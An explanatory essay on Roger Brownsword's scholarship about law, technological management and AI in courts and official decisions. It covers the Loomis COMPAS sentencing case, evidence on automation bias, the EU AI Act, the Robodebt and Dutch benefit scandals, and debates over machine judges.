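# Roger Brownsword on AI in Courts, Official Decisions and Legal Services

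## Brownsword's account of law and technology

Roger Brownsword is a British legal scholar who studies how new technologies affect legal rules, and what follows when governments and companies use technology for work that rules, judges and officials used to do. He has professorial posts at King's College London and Bournemouth University, and with Han Somsen of Tilburg University he was founding general editor of the journal *Law, Innovation and Technology*. Bournemouth University's *Professor Roger Brownsword* lists contract law, legal theory and bioethics among his other fields. His books *Law, Technology and Society* (2019) and *Law 3.0* (2020) set out the scheme on which his later work builds. Since then he has widened his subject from law to "governance", meaning any project for steering conduct, whether through legal rules, ethics, markets or computer code. In *The Future of Governance*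 (2024) he introduces law as one mode of governance among several, and in *Law, Technology and Governance* (2025) he measures legal and technological projects against a single idea of good governance. His newest book, *The Evolution of Law, Regulation and Technology* (2027), treats this turn as the next phase of the field. In *Five conversations and new directions for law and technology* (2025), he explains that with this wider subject lawyers no longer need to agonise over whether code "is" law. A judge's ruling, an automated decision and a locked gate all govern people, and lawyers can ask which of them governs better.

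### Gatwick and the three ways of thinking

Shortly before Christmas 2018, there were reports of an unauthorised drone near the airfield at London Gatwick. The airport suspended all flights and stayed closed for two days. City AM's *After Gatwick, how do we prevent future drone chaos?* gives an estimated cost of more than £50 million. Nobody produced any footage of the drone. The legal theorist William Lucy, who uses the episode to introduce Brownsword's 2019 and 2020 books in his review *Law School 2061*, mentions that some people doubt the drone existed. This doubt doesn't undermine the example, because Brownsword is interested in how people argued about the remedy.

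Law 1.0 is his name for reasoning that applies existing general rules and principles to the facts and values their coherence. In the Gatwick case, a lawyer reasoning this way asks whether the drone flight broke existing law. The law firm Bird & Bird does this in its note *Gatwick airport drone chaos*, which sets out the offence of intentionally using a device to disrupt an aerodrome so as to endanger its safe operation. The firm finds it hard to see how the conduct fell outside that offence. In *Law Disrupted, Law Re-Imagined, Law Re-Invented*, Brownsword (2019) called this mind-set "coherentist" and described it as the natural language of litigators and judges. Faced with something new, they look for the existing category it fits, asking, for example, whether an email is an instantaneous communication. He thinks the habit suits a world that changes slowly, "the age of the horse".

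In Law 2.0, the question is instead whether the rules serve the policy behind them. The British Airline Pilots' Association told reporters that the exclusion zones around airfields were too small and poorly enforced. The government promised the police new powers and widened the exclusion zone from one kilometre to five. Brownsword traces this way of thinking to industrialisation. From the middle of the nineteenth century, courts in England and the United States began to convict people who sold adulterated food or polluted waterways without proof that they had meant to, because the aim was public safety and proving intent took up prosecutors' time. The Law Commission, which recommends law reform in England and Wales, still reasoned this way in May 2026, when it concluded in *Aviation Autonomy* (2026) that the framework for drones was "on the whole fit for purpose" but needed clarifying and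 supplementing in places.

Law 3.0 treats technology as a possible solution as well as a problem, and technology can supplement the rules or replace them. For Gatwick, that meant geo-fencing, which is software that keeps a drone out of the airspace around an airfield, or equipment to disable a drone that gets through. These measures are attractive if Bird & Bird are right that the rules were hard to enforce because drones are small and their operators are elsewhere. Widening a no-fly zone from one kilometre to five does not stop someone who is willing to fly inside it. Geo-fencing works without the operator's cooperation, but not every drone has it. Lucy cites a 2019 statement by Britain's air traffic service that "most modern, high-end" drones carried it, which leaves out older and cheaper ones. In his essay *Law 3.0* (2020), Brownsword writes that such measures make it "more difficult"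 for drones to get near airfields.

The three ways of thinking coexist. The forum for Law 1.0 is the courts, and for Law 2.0 it is ministries and legislatures. Brownsword and Somsen complain in *Law, Innovation and Technology* (2021) that Law 3.0 has no settled forum. They say that police forces, tax authorities, banks and technology companies adopt technical measures without prior public debate, so the conversation is "everywhere and yet, publicly, transparently, and officially, nowhere".

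Brownsword borrows a second example, about liability, from the writer John Frank Weaver. A child being minded by a robot in a shopping mall runs off and trips an elderly woman, and the question is whether the parents are liable. A Law 1.0 lawyer reasons about fault and causation. A Law 2.0 regulator would have insisted on an agreed compensation scheme before licensing robot babysitters. The Law 3.0 answer might be an invisible fence that the child cannot cross, which would prevent the accident and leave nothing for a court to decide.

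That fence is an example of technological management, an idea central to most of Brownsword's later argument. It means controlling conduct by design or automation, either by making the unwanted act impossible or by removing people from the process altogether. In Brownsword's account, a regulator with a view about what people should or should not do could express that view as a rule. Instead, it builds the view into a product, place or process, which limits what people can do rather than telling them what they ought to do. Technological management works entirely before a wrong occurs, whereas punishment and compensation come afterwards.

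Many technologies stop short of this. Brownsword arranges the options for controlling speeding, for example, on a spectrum from soft to hard. A dashboard warning is soft, and a car that reports its driver to a central registry is harder, but the driver can still speed in both cases. The driver loses that choice only when the car limits its own speed. When a device only supports a rule, the rule still governs what people do, so much of what people proposed after Gatwick was an offshoot of Law 2.0. People do not always accept the hard end of the spectrum. In 1974 the US Congress turned against a system that immobilised a car unless its occupants wore seat belts, though the Department of Transportation estimated that it would save 7,000 lives a year.

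### Why law leaves people discontented

Rules have always been breakable, so Brownsword needs to explain why anyone would now replace them with machines. His explanation is discontent with law, the subject of his book *Technology, Humans, and Discontent with the Law* (2024). He traces this discontent to three features of law: humans run it, it relies on rules, and it governs people who disagree with one another. His evidence is a wide assortment of examples from other people's work, and he says that he brings no new empirical findings. He does more to explain why discontent is reasonable than to measure how much of it there is.

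Human judges hand down inconsistent sentences for similar crimes, and officials take bribes or drift towards the interests of the firms they oversee. *Law, Technology, and Our Governance Dilemma* (Brownsword, 2024) gives the example of the US Federal Communications Commission, whose allocation of radio and television spectrum has tended to favour a few large incumbents. Litigants face delay and expense, and for many, justice is out of reach. A machine that treats like cases alike and takes no bribes has obvious appeal for a court with a backlog. Technology appeals to politicians too. Brownsword quotes the former prime minister Tony Blair, who argued in 2025 that it could give Britain a smaller state with "greater efficiency at lower cost".

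For Brownsword, the problem with rules is their "affordances", the room they leave for differing interpretations and for disobedience. He illustrates both with Isaac Asimov's first law for robots, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to allow one to come to harm. If "harm" is wider than "injury", the law protects people better against a robot's inaction than against its acts, which seems odd. If the same rule were addressed to humans, the puzzles of meaning would remain, and people could also ignore it. Courts spend much of their time interpreting terms such as "reasonableness" and "good faith", and police forces spend much of theirs dealing with disobedience. Automated adjudication, in which a machine decides the case in place of a judge or official, offers a uniform interpretation. Technological management goes further and removes the opportunity to disobey.

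Technology is a poor remedy for discontent that comes from disagreement. People differ over assisted dying, gambling, drugs and much else, and on many such questions Brownsword sees no single right answer, only a range of reasonable compromises that will each leave somebody unhappy. Judges who rule on contested rights face accusations of doing politics. They and the officials around them may be tempted to use a machine, because its output looks neutral and because a physical barrier works on people whether or not they accept the policy behind it. But somebody still has to decide what the machine will enforce, and people will disagree about that decision instead. Brownsword acknowledges this problem. In his chapter *Technology As Regulation*, he expects discontent with law to build support for technological tools, but he also expects resistance wherever the tools offend dignity or privacy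 or come from people whom the public does not trust.

### Three levels of responsibility

Brownsword sets limits on what those who govern may do by ranking their responsibilities. He has kept this ranking in much the same form since 2019.

The highest level consists of the foundational conditions that any human community needs, whatever its politics: a habitable planet, peaceful co-existence and a setting that supports human agency (people's capacity to choose their own purposes and act on them). Brownsword earlier called these conditions the global commons. The middle level consists of the fundamental values that give a community its particular identity, such as human rights or human dignity. The lowest level is the everyday balancing of legitimate interests, such as those of innovators who want light regulation and consumers who want protection. When levels conflict, the higher one takes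 priority.

Only the foundational conditions are non-negotiable. Fundamental values bind those who govern a community that holds them, but other communities may hold different values, and people within a community argue about what theirs require. The balance of ordinary interests is negotiable in every community. In the 2020 essay, Brownsword turned this ranking into a test he calls the triple licence, which a technological measure must pass at all three levels before anyone uses it to regulate.

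Brownsword thinks courts blur his top two categories, foundational conditions and fundamental values. In April 2024 the European Court of Human Rights held that Switzerland had breached the applicants' right to private life by doing too little about climate change. In his view, the judges stretched a fundamental value to cover a foundational condition. He thinks they should have said that the right to private life presupposes a liveable climate, and that any court may hear a complaint about such presuppositions as long as no better forum exists.

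Agency is the condition that matters most for technological management. Brownsword takes a thought experiment from the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who imagines an ancient Athens whose laws steer people so smoothly that they hardly notice them. The citizens almost never do wrong, but they cannot explain why what they do is good, so Brownsword concludes that they are not moral beings. Lucy usefully compares agency to playing the piano, because people get better or worse at it and need practice. A lifetime among locked gates might therefore damage a person's agency, though a single locked gate would not.

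This is also where the scheme is least firm. Planetary limits can be measured at least roughly, but there is no similar way to measure how much freedom to do wrong people need in order to remain moral agents. Brownsword concedes that deciding what belongs in the top level will be controversial. The ranking places agency above convenience, but a regulator must still decide whether a given automated court or self-limiting car threatens agency at all.

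### "Human-centric" and the governance dilemma

In 2019 the European Union's expert group on AI called for AI to be "human-centric", and the European Commission then asked for "appropriate involvement by human beings" in high-risk uses. Brownsword and Somsen reply that nobody knows what this means until somebody specifies what kind of involvement is appropriate, and how much. Brownsword's first thoughts on the term "human-centric", in 2024, were that such AI would not harm or degrade people, would align with human purposes, and would leave humans in control with the final word. These aims can conflict. For example, a machine that settled small claims quickly and accurately would serve the people who bring them, but it would take the final word away from a human.

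Human-centricity also has no fixed place among the three levels. In a community that treats it as a fundamental value, it constrains every policy. In other communities, Brownsword notes, it may be only one preference to weigh against others. He suspects that it goes deeper "than perhaps even the EU appreciates", to the foundational conditions, because a world with no room for human agency would fail people whatever their constitution said.

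Brownsword (2024) describes a dilemma that follows from this. Much of what people dislike about law comes from its being human, yet they are also attached to its being human. Technology offers more efficient governance, but it displaces people from a system that, though imperfect, is their own. The more directly a tool addresses the causes of people's discontent, the less human governance becomes. Jurists used to defend the rule of law by comparing it with lawlessness, but that defence does not help here because, as Brownsword (2022) points out in *Law, authority, and respect*, law's rival is now a technology that promises to govern better than humans with rules.

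Both halves of the dilemma rest on assumptions that can fail. If the machines are not as good as their promoters say, keeping humans means giving up less. Brownsword suggests this may be so when he predicts that, for some time, the limits people set in the name of human-centricity will mostly match what the machines cannot yet do reliably. He thinks the principle will make a real difference only once the machines become much smarter. His best guess is a long negotiation over hybrids of rules and tools, in which communities keep redrawing their red lines, and he does not expect a final settlement.

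Brownsword distinguishes three scenarios by what the technology displaces. In the first, AI assists the humans who govern, as when a risk score informs a judge's sentence, the issue in the American case of *Loomis*. Both the rules and the human decision-maker stay in place. In the second, AI replaces those humans, as eBay's automated system for resolving disputes already does, so the rules remain but a machine applies them. In the third, design controls conduct directly, as when a golf cart stops before it reaches the green or an airport gate opens only to a valid boarding pass. This removes both the rules and the people who interpret them.

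## AI that advises judges and lawyers: the Loomis sentencing case

Brownsword's main example of AI assisting a human decision-maker is *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, a criminal appeal that the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. The question was whether a judge could consider a software-generated risk score when neither the judge nor the defendant could find out how it was calculated.

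### The sentence and the appeal

Prosecutors in La Crosse County believed Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. They charged him with five offences, including recklessly endangering safety and possessing a firearm as a felon. Loomis said he had no part in the shooting and had only driven the car afterwards. Under a plea agreement, he admitted two of the less serious charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The prosecution dropped the other three on the basis that they would be "read in", which in Wisconsin means the judge may still consider them at sentencing.

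The judge ordered a background report, which came with an assessment from COMPAS, a program made by Northpointe. COMPAS uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to score the risks of reoffending before trial, reoffending in general and violent reoffending, each from one to ten. Loomis scored high on all three. Each score reflects how often a group of people with a similar history reoffends. Wisconsin's corrections department used COMPAS to plan supervision and treatment, and the background report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether an offender went to prison or how severe the sentence was.

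The prosecutor urged the judge to use the COMPAS results for the sentence anyway. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the results of the risk tools, and sentenced him to eleven years, six in prison and five under supervision.

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, arguing that the use of the score had violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure. He could not check whether the score was accurate because Northpointe treated its formula as a trade secret. He also objected that the score was about groups, although he was entitled to an individual sentence, and that the software took account of his sex. An expert witness for the defence said the court did not know whether COMPAS was comparing Loomis with people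 from Wisconsin, New York or California. The judge replied that he had used the score only to corroborate his own findings and would have passed the same sentence without it.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence without dissent. On secrecy, it held that Loomis could check the 21 answers about his record listed in the report and argue that the score was wrong. It accepted that a sentence determined by group data would raise due process problems, but said that a score weighed with other factors gave the judge fuller information. Men reoffend more often than women, so the court thought a tool that ignored sex would misclassify both.

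Under the court's conditions, a judge may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and may not treat a score as the deciding factor in whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community. The judge must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any background report with a COMPAS score must carry written warnings, among them that the formula is secret, that nobody has yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population and that its makers did not design it for sentencing.

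These conditions are less clear than they look. The court approved using scores to divert low-risk offenders from prison, but it is hard to see how a judge could do that without using the score to help decide who goes to prison. The court also found that the sentencing judge had given the COMPAS score "little or no weight". It relied mainly on the judge's own later statement, although he had named the risk tools among his reasons at sentencing.

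### Considering a score and relying on it

Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote a concurrence in Loomis to say that a court may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it. She used dictionary definitions, under which relying on something means depending on it and considering it means weighing it along with other things. She thought that the majority had used the two words interchangeably, and she worried that judges would read its opinion as permission to rely on the score. The majority's own test, that the score must not be determinative, is looser, because a judge could depend on a score quite heavily without letting it settle the outcome by itself.

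Brownsword correctly credits the line to the Chief Justice and builds his reading of the case on it. He concludes that the legitimate function of COMPAS is to assist judges, not replace them, which he thinks echoes the EU's demand for human-centric AI. Yet he writes in his summary of the facts that the trial court "duly relied" on the assessment, which would have made the sentence unlawful by Roggensack's definition. This small slip shows how hard the distinction is to apply from outside. An observer who hears a judge mention a score and then pass sentence cannot tell whether the judge considered the score or relied on it.

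Another concurring judge, Shirley Abrahamson, would have required judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record in each case, to give observers more information. She also complained that her court did not understand COMPAS. The court had refused Northpointe's request to file a brief explaining it, then repeatedly asked the lawyers on both sides how it worked and got few answers.

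### The dispute over racial bias

The required warnings also mention race. The court cited a ProPublica investigation published seven weeks earlier, as the news organisation's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016) noted. The investigation covered more than 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida. Among those who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of black defendants as higher risk, against 23% of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 48% of white defendants as low risk, against 28% of black defendants. Northpointe disputed the analysis and argued that black and white defendants with the same score were about equally likely to reoffend.

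Both sides can be right, because the two standards of fairness conflict. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, explain that no tool can satisfy both when the groups reoffend at different rates, barring very unusual circumstances. Suppose that in each of two groups, 60% of the people labelled high risk reoffend, as do 20% of those labelled low risk. If half of the first group reoffends overall, the tool must label 75 people in every 100 as high risk, including 30 of the 50 who would not reoffend. If 30% of the second group reoffends, the tool labels only 25 in every 100 as high risk, including 10 of the 70 who would not reoffend. Each label carries the same reoffending rate in both groups, but people who would not reoffend are about four times as likely to be labelled high risk in the first group as in the second. Someone still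 has to choose which kind of fairness matters more, even if the report carries a warning.

### Do judges keep their distance?

Brownsword doubts that judges can in practice keep a critical distance from the tools they use. He cites books about AI in hiring and employment, not evidence about courts. His worry is reasonable, since psychologists have documented "automation bias", the tendency to defer to a machine's advice when other information should count too. But the research on judges mostly shows them ignoring the tools' advice.

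The best test comes from Wisconsin itself. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) report a randomised trial at bail hearings in Dane County, where a judge decides whether to release an arrested person on a signature or demand cash. The tool, the Public Safety Assessment, scores people on nine factors covering their age and criminal history, and a fixed formula uses the scores to recommend one option or the other. The judge saw the recommendation in 948 randomly selected cases and departed from it in about 25% of them. In the other 943 cases, the judge did not see the recommendation and the decision differed from it 30% of the time. Seeing the recommendation therefore reduced disagreement with it by only 5.6 percentage points.

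The tool did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. Nobody can observe what a detained person would have done if released, but random assignment let the researchers estimate the difference in error rates between the two sets of cases, and they found no significant change. This judge was right not to rely on the tool completely. Following it every time would have been worse than leaving the judge to decide alone, largely because it recommended cash bail for too many people who would not have offended.

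Dyevre and Shahvaroughi likewise conclude that risk tools have so far had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that judges often override them. In one laboratory experiment they describe, people who saw an algorithm's advice changed their prediction in only 7% of cases. Virginia is a partial exception. In a study of more than 50,000 convictions there, described in Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* (2024), risk scores made judges markedly more likely to spare low-risk offenders jail. But the judges kept their discretion, and they still appeared to discriminate against black offenders.

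A judge who ignores a tool's advice may be rejecting good advice rather than exercising critical distance. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi discuss an economic study of bail decisions, led by Jon Kleinberg, in which judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk of misconduct almost as often as those with a 48% risk. In the researchers' simulations, a machine-learning model could have cut crime by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%. If a tool is that much better than the judge, keeping a distance from its advice also harms people.

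The evidence also comes from simple software. Most risk tools in use give the judge a number or a recommendation based on older statistical methods, and COMPAS itself seems to work much like a linear formula. A current language model can read the case file and write a fluent argument for a particular sentence, which a judge may find harder to set aside than a bar chart. Brownsword's doubt therefore looks overstated for the tools in *Loomis*, but it is largely untested for the tools judges are likely to use next.

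The public may not notice if judges do start to defer. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) asked 7,651 participants about sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human who had first consulted an algorithm's recommendation. Participants thought decisions by the algorithm alone were less fair than decisions by a human. Giving a human the final say removed that gap overall, even when the human barely scrutinised the recommendation, though not completely in every group of participants. These results measure how fair a procedure seems rather than how fair it is, but they suggest that a court could satisfy most people by having a judge sign whatever the algorithm recommended, which is the outcome Brownsword fears.

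### Brownsword and Harel on smart machines

In 2019, Brownsword and the legal philosopher Alon Harel introduced a journal issue on smart machines in criminal justice. They thought the *Loomis* ruling might be a first step towards larger and more worrying changes. In their account, criminal justice is moving from tools that assist professionals to tools that replace them, and from punishing crimes to preventing them. Cambridge University Press' *A Special Issue of the IJLIC on Law, Liberty and Technology*, a blog post about the issue, called for community-wide discussion of automated justice and the errors it would make.

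Brownsword and Harel took the case for assistance seriously. One of their contributors, Vincent Chiao, proposed that software could show a judge the normal sentence for a given kind of case, which might make sentences more consistent. Chiao also argued that human judges set a low bar, because they can be biased and cannot always explain their decisions. Brownsword and Harel agreed that machines might do better in some of these respects. They were more worried about which errors officials would tolerate. When a released prisoner commits a crime, everyone can see the mistake, but nobody learns that a person kept in prison would have done no harm. Officials may therefore favour tools that catch more dangerous people, even if they also detain more harmless ones. The Dane County tool erred in that direction, and the judge there was usually more lenient than the tool.

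Their most useful argument is that as the machines improve, a human who believes the machine is better has little reason to overrule it, so the power to overrule becomes "little more than an empty gesture". They also expected little from individual complaints, because most defendants lack the money and expertise to challenge a machine's decision. They thought regulators would do the checking, by licensing tools before use and auditing them afterwards. Loomis's case supports them. He could correct a wrong answer about his arrest record, but he could not test the formula, and the state had not tested it on its own population either.

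### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, takes a similar regulatory approach. It classes as high-risk any AI system meant to help a court research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case, but not software for purely administrative tasks. Its preamble states, as Brownsword does, that AI may support judges but a human must still make the final decision. The Act also addresses his doubt directly by requiring that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to stay aware of automation bias and disregard the system's output.

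The EU's AI Act differs from *Loomis* mainly in putting duties on the companies that make such systems. They must test and document their systems and give users enough information to interpret the results. The Wisconsin court let Northpointe keep its method secret and told judges to be careful. Users who know about automation bias can still fall into it, and a written duty to stay alert could become as routine as Wisconsin's written warnings. The Act's high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying those for systems of this kind until as late as December 2027.

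### Lawyers, clients and law schools

Brownsword has written much less about lawyers than about judges. In the 2024 article that discusses *Loomis*, he predicts in a single sentence that people will be discontented both with lawyers who use new tools and with those who don't. He doesn't give reasons, but a client may resent paying a lawyer's rates for a machine's draft, or worry that the draft is wrong. Another may resent paying for ten hours of work that software could have done in minutes.

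Brownsword counts cost and delay among the reasons for discontent with law, and they also weaken the case for insisting that AI should only assist. A convicted defendant will face a human judge whether or not the court buys COMPAS. But someone owed a small sum may have no lawyer, and without a machine would often have to give up the claim.

In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority announced that it had authorised Garfield.Law, an English firm, to provide legal services through AI. The firm helps small businesses recover unpaid debts in the small claims court. The regulator says the system takes a step only when the client approves it, and does not propose case law, which language models sometimes invent. Named solicitors remain accountable for the work. This keeps humans responsible, as Brownsword would want, but the software does much of what a junior lawyer would otherwise do. Making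 claims cheaper may also lead people to bring more of them, which would not help with delay.

Lucy finds the outline of a curriculum for a "Law School 3.0", named after Law 3.0, in Brownsword's books. Its students would learn to compare legal and technological solutions to a problem without favouring either. They would ask how ideals such as the rule of law apply to technology that controls people without rules, and they would revise the standard accounts of contract, tort, criminal law and privacy. In his 2025 article, Brownsword notes the view that lawyers should help build digital tools and that their training should cover programming languages. His own priority is the wider study of governance, so his textbook *The Future of Governance* moves courts, judges and disputes away from the centre of the subject.

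This would be good training for someone who drafts drone regulations. It is less useful to a solicitor deciding whether to trust an AI-written claim before filing it, or to a defence lawyer explaining to a judge why a risk score is wrong. Loomis's lawyer needed to be able to explain that, but when the Supreme Court asked how COMPAS worked, neither side could say much.

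## AI that decides in place of judges and officials

In Brownsword's second scenario, the rules stay the same but a machine applies them instead of a person. His 2024 article gives four examples of automated adjudication, or something close to it: eBay's dispute centre, China's internet courts, and welfare scandals in the Netherlands and Australia. A machine made the decisions only at eBay and in Australia, and the Australian system did little more than divide annual income by 26 to estimate fortnightly income.

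### eBay and the Chinese internet courts

An eBay buyer whose parcel never arrives can open a claim, and the seller can reply. If they cannot agree, eBay closes the case under its own policy. Many of these disputes depend on something software can check, such as whether the courier's record shows a delivery. Sir Geoffrey Vos (2026) said in *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary* that eBay decides 60 million disputes a year within 24 hours, and that 90% end, "we are told", without human intervention. He gave the lecture as Master of the Rolls, the head of civil justice in England and Wales. His figures are not official, and they do not separate the disputes that software decided from those the parties settled themselves. The loser can appeal to eBay with new evidence, usually within 30 days, and can still go to court. People evidently tolerate an automated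 ruling on a lost parcel, but that is weak evidence about what they would accept from a court.

China's internet courts are less automated than Brownsword's account suggests. He repeats a report that China is "leading the way" with AI courts for e-commerce and intellectual property disputes. Hangzhou opened the first internet court in 2017, and Beijing and Guangzhou followed in 2018. Parties file documents and attend hearings online, and software helps with transcripts and drafting, but human judges decide the cases and the loser can appeal. In December 2022 the Supreme People's Court told all Chinese courts that AI may not replace a judge's decision, however far the technology advances. Since November 2025, new rules have steered the internet courts towards disputes over data, privacy and virtual property, where there is less settled law for a machine to copy. China's AI tool for criminal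 sentencing also keeps a human in the loop, according to Vos, though he wonders how much time judges will spend checking its advice. These are all examples of AI that assists judges, as in *Loomis*.

### Two welfare scandals

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from 2015 to 2019 and looked for people who had received too much in benefits. Entitlement depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the scheme took annual income figures from the tax office, divided them by 26, and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, lost the job, and honestly claimed benefits for the second half. The system would treat that person as having earned A$1,000 in each of the thirteen fortnights when they had earned nothing, and would record a debt. The scheme did not use AI, and anyone could have found the mistake with simple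 arithmetic. Automation increased the volume, since officials had checked about 20,000 mismatches a year by hand and the new system produced about 20,000 a week.

Recipients had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips several years old. They could ask for an internal review and then go to a tribunal. From 2017, tribunal members ruled that averaging alone did not prove a debt. The department did not appeal those rulings but kept using the method on everyone else. The government conceded a test case in November 2019. The Federal Court later found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected A$751 million of it. A royal commission in 2023 called the scheme "neither fair nor legal", and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

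From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a machine learning model for childcare benefit, but only to score applications and send the riskiest to officials for checking. Lack of Dutch nationality could raise the score, and the officials did not know why the model had picked a file. The worst harm came when officials demanded whole years of benefit back, often tens of thousands of euros, over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. Parents could appeal to the courts, but until October 2019 the highest administrative court agreed with the tax authority that the law required full repayment. The cabinet resigned in January 2021 after a damning parliamentary report. That December, the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data. The government has since recognised some 40,000 parents as victims.

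Brownsword calls both of these "AI scandals" and concludes that people should closely examine claims made for automated governance. The conclusion is sound, but the label obscures what went wrong. A law about AI would not have covered Robodebt, and a rule that a human must decide would not have protected the Dutch parents, because humans did decide. People in both countries could also appeal to a human, but the Australian department ignored the tribunal when it got the answer right, and Dutch judges made the wrong decision for years.

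### Predicting an outcome and deciding a case

Some lawyers expect AI to become far more capable. In *From Rule of Law to Legal Singularity*, the introduction to a book of essays on whether law is computable, Deakin and Markou (2020) discuss the "legal singularity". The legal scholar and entrepreneur Benjamin Alarie uses this term for the point at which more data and better pattern recognition produce a legal system that no person can completely understand. Deakin and Markou also quote Eugene Volokh, an American law professor, who thinks that if a machine reliably writes opinions that lawyers find sound, courts should accept them, however it produced them.

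Brownsword replies that adjudicating a dispute is different from predicting its outcome. He accepts that a machine might predict better than humans how an agreed rule will apply to agreed facts. But the parties to a real dispute seldom agree on either. A judge must find the facts, infer what people intended, interpret contested concepts, and determine which rule applies.

Suppose a café owner orders a £4,000 ice-cream freezer for delivery "in good time for the season". It arrives on 20 June and she refuses to take it, so the supplier sues for the price. She says she told the salesman on the phone that the season started on 1 June, and that he replied "no problem". He denies she told him. The judge must decide whom to believe and, if the judge believes her, whether "no problem" shows that the firm meant to promise that date. The judge must also decide what "in good time" means, which may differ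 between a seaside café and a city one. Then the judge must choose a rule. The owner could reject the freezer if the timing was essential to the bargain. Otherwise, she must pay for it and can claim only for the sales she lost.

A program trained on a thousand late-delivery cases might calculate that buyers in her position win 70% of the time. This would help her decide whether to settle. It would not establish what she said on the phone, and a court would have to decide either that she had the right to reject the freezer or that she did not.

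Even an accurate prediction can be an unfair basis for a decision. *From Erewhon to AlphaGo*, Brownsword's 2017 paper on smart machines and human dignity, discusses a 1991 English case about credit checks that used the records of previous occupants of the applicant's address. The tribunal accepted that these records had predictive value but still held that using them was unfair to the applicant. Brownsword thinks the objection is more serious in criminal justice, where a machine might use other people's data to keep someone in prison.

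His distinction works best against software that forecasts results from past cases. Instead of forecasting how a judge would rule on the freezer, a language model can read the witness statements, assess which witnesses are credible, interpret the phrase and choose a rule. It might do this badly, but it would be attempting every task on Brownsword's list. This holds even though the model works by predicting words, because the list describes tasks rather than the mechanism used to perform them.

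Samuel (2023), in *Is Legal Knowledge Regressing (Thanks to AI)?*, a review of Deakin and Markou's book, develops the difficulty about facts with a problem from Roman law. One man mortally wounds a slave, and another then strikes a blow that kills him at once. The jurist Ulpian saw two separate events and held the first attacker liable only for wounding. Julian saw one episode and held both liable for killing, partly because he thought it more absurd to let a wrong go unpunished. More evidence would not have settled their disagreement. Samuel suggests that a panel of robots could be programmed with different outlooks, but he thinks this would defeat part of the purpose of replacing human judges. This is a good argument against the claim that AI can find a single correct answer to every case. It is a weaker objection where a court just needs a decision, because human judges also disagree,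 and legal systems resolve this by giving one of them the last word.

### Guilty minds and machine-written reasons

Most serious crimes require a guilty mind, such as an intention to kill or recklessness about causing injury. Brownsword asks whether anyone could train AI to recognise one, and leaves the question open. Jurors infer intent from what the defendant did, said and knew, so a machine with the same evidence is not obviously worse placed. But it would learn from past verdicts, which record only what courts concluded about defendants' minds. In the Erewhon paper, Brownsword raised a different worry, which he took from the criminal law scholar Nicola Lacey. A machine that works from profiles may judge defendants by what sort of people they are, when the law is supposed to judge them by what they chose to do.

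Strict liability offences need no guilty mind, so cases involving them look easier to automate. Brownsword asks why people who accept a fine without proof of fault should not also accept one from a machine. Britain's Parliament took a step in this direction with a 2022 Act, which provides for defendants who plead guilty online to certain minor offences to choose an automatic conviction and a fixed penalty. The software does not have to decide any facts, because the defendant has admitted the offence. A contested case would be harder to automate. A shopkeeper accused of selling contaminated food, for example, may say that it came from another shop, or that she took every reasonable precaution, which the law often allows as a defence.

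Brownsword also doubts that AI could give reasons of the kind common-law courts expect. A description of how the AI reached its result would look nothing like a judgment, and publishing an inscrutable algorithm would hardly help. He then asks whether a second AI could write the reasons a human judge might have given, and whether that would be enough.

Reasons written by a second machine would suffice for some purposes. If they misread the contract, an appeal court could see the mistake and overturn the decision, whether a person or a machine had written them. But they might not show why the first machine decided as it did. If the Dutch risk model had decided claims itself, with a reason-writer attached, nationality might have determined the outcome while the reason-writer produced a plausible paragraph about a missing signature. The parent would then have appealed about the signature. One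 could test such a system by asking the reason-writer to justify the opposite outcome. If it did so just as well, its reasons would be no evidence of how the first machine had decided.

Human judges rationalise too. But a judge who finds, while writing a judgment, that the reasons do not hold up can change the decision, which a system that only writes reasons for another system's decision cannot do. A single system whose reasoning determined its answer would be more accountable, if someone could show that it worked that way.

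In 2017 Brownsword considered a more demanding remedy. He used an example from the legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops, in which an automated system refuses a street-food seller a licence on security grounds. If the refusal rested on one fact, such as a twenty-year-old drugs conviction, the authorities should disclose that fact to the seller, who could then dispute it. If the algorithm combined many factors, independent auditors might have to check it. Brownsword thought due process would "quite possibly" also require a final hearing before a human.

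### The case for and against machine judges

Richard Susskind, who writes on the future of legal services, is the best-known advocate of taking machine judges seriously. In 1986 he wrote of the prospect with horror, and he has since mocked his younger self as a "luddite" for it. He now bases his case on results, arguing that people with a legal problem mostly want it resolved and that many will never get a hearing before a wise and patient judge.

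The philosopher John Tasioulas replies that results are only part of what people are owed. They also need an explanation, someone who can answer for the decision, and reciprocity between judge and judged, who live under the same law. He concludes that replacing judges with machines has drawbacks that a count of correct outcomes leaves out, though he does not rule it out. Lucy, who is more hostile to algorithmic judging, treats the ordinary understanding of what judges do as the default account of adjudication. He argues that supporters of algorithmic judging cannot reject that account without rejecting adjudication itself.

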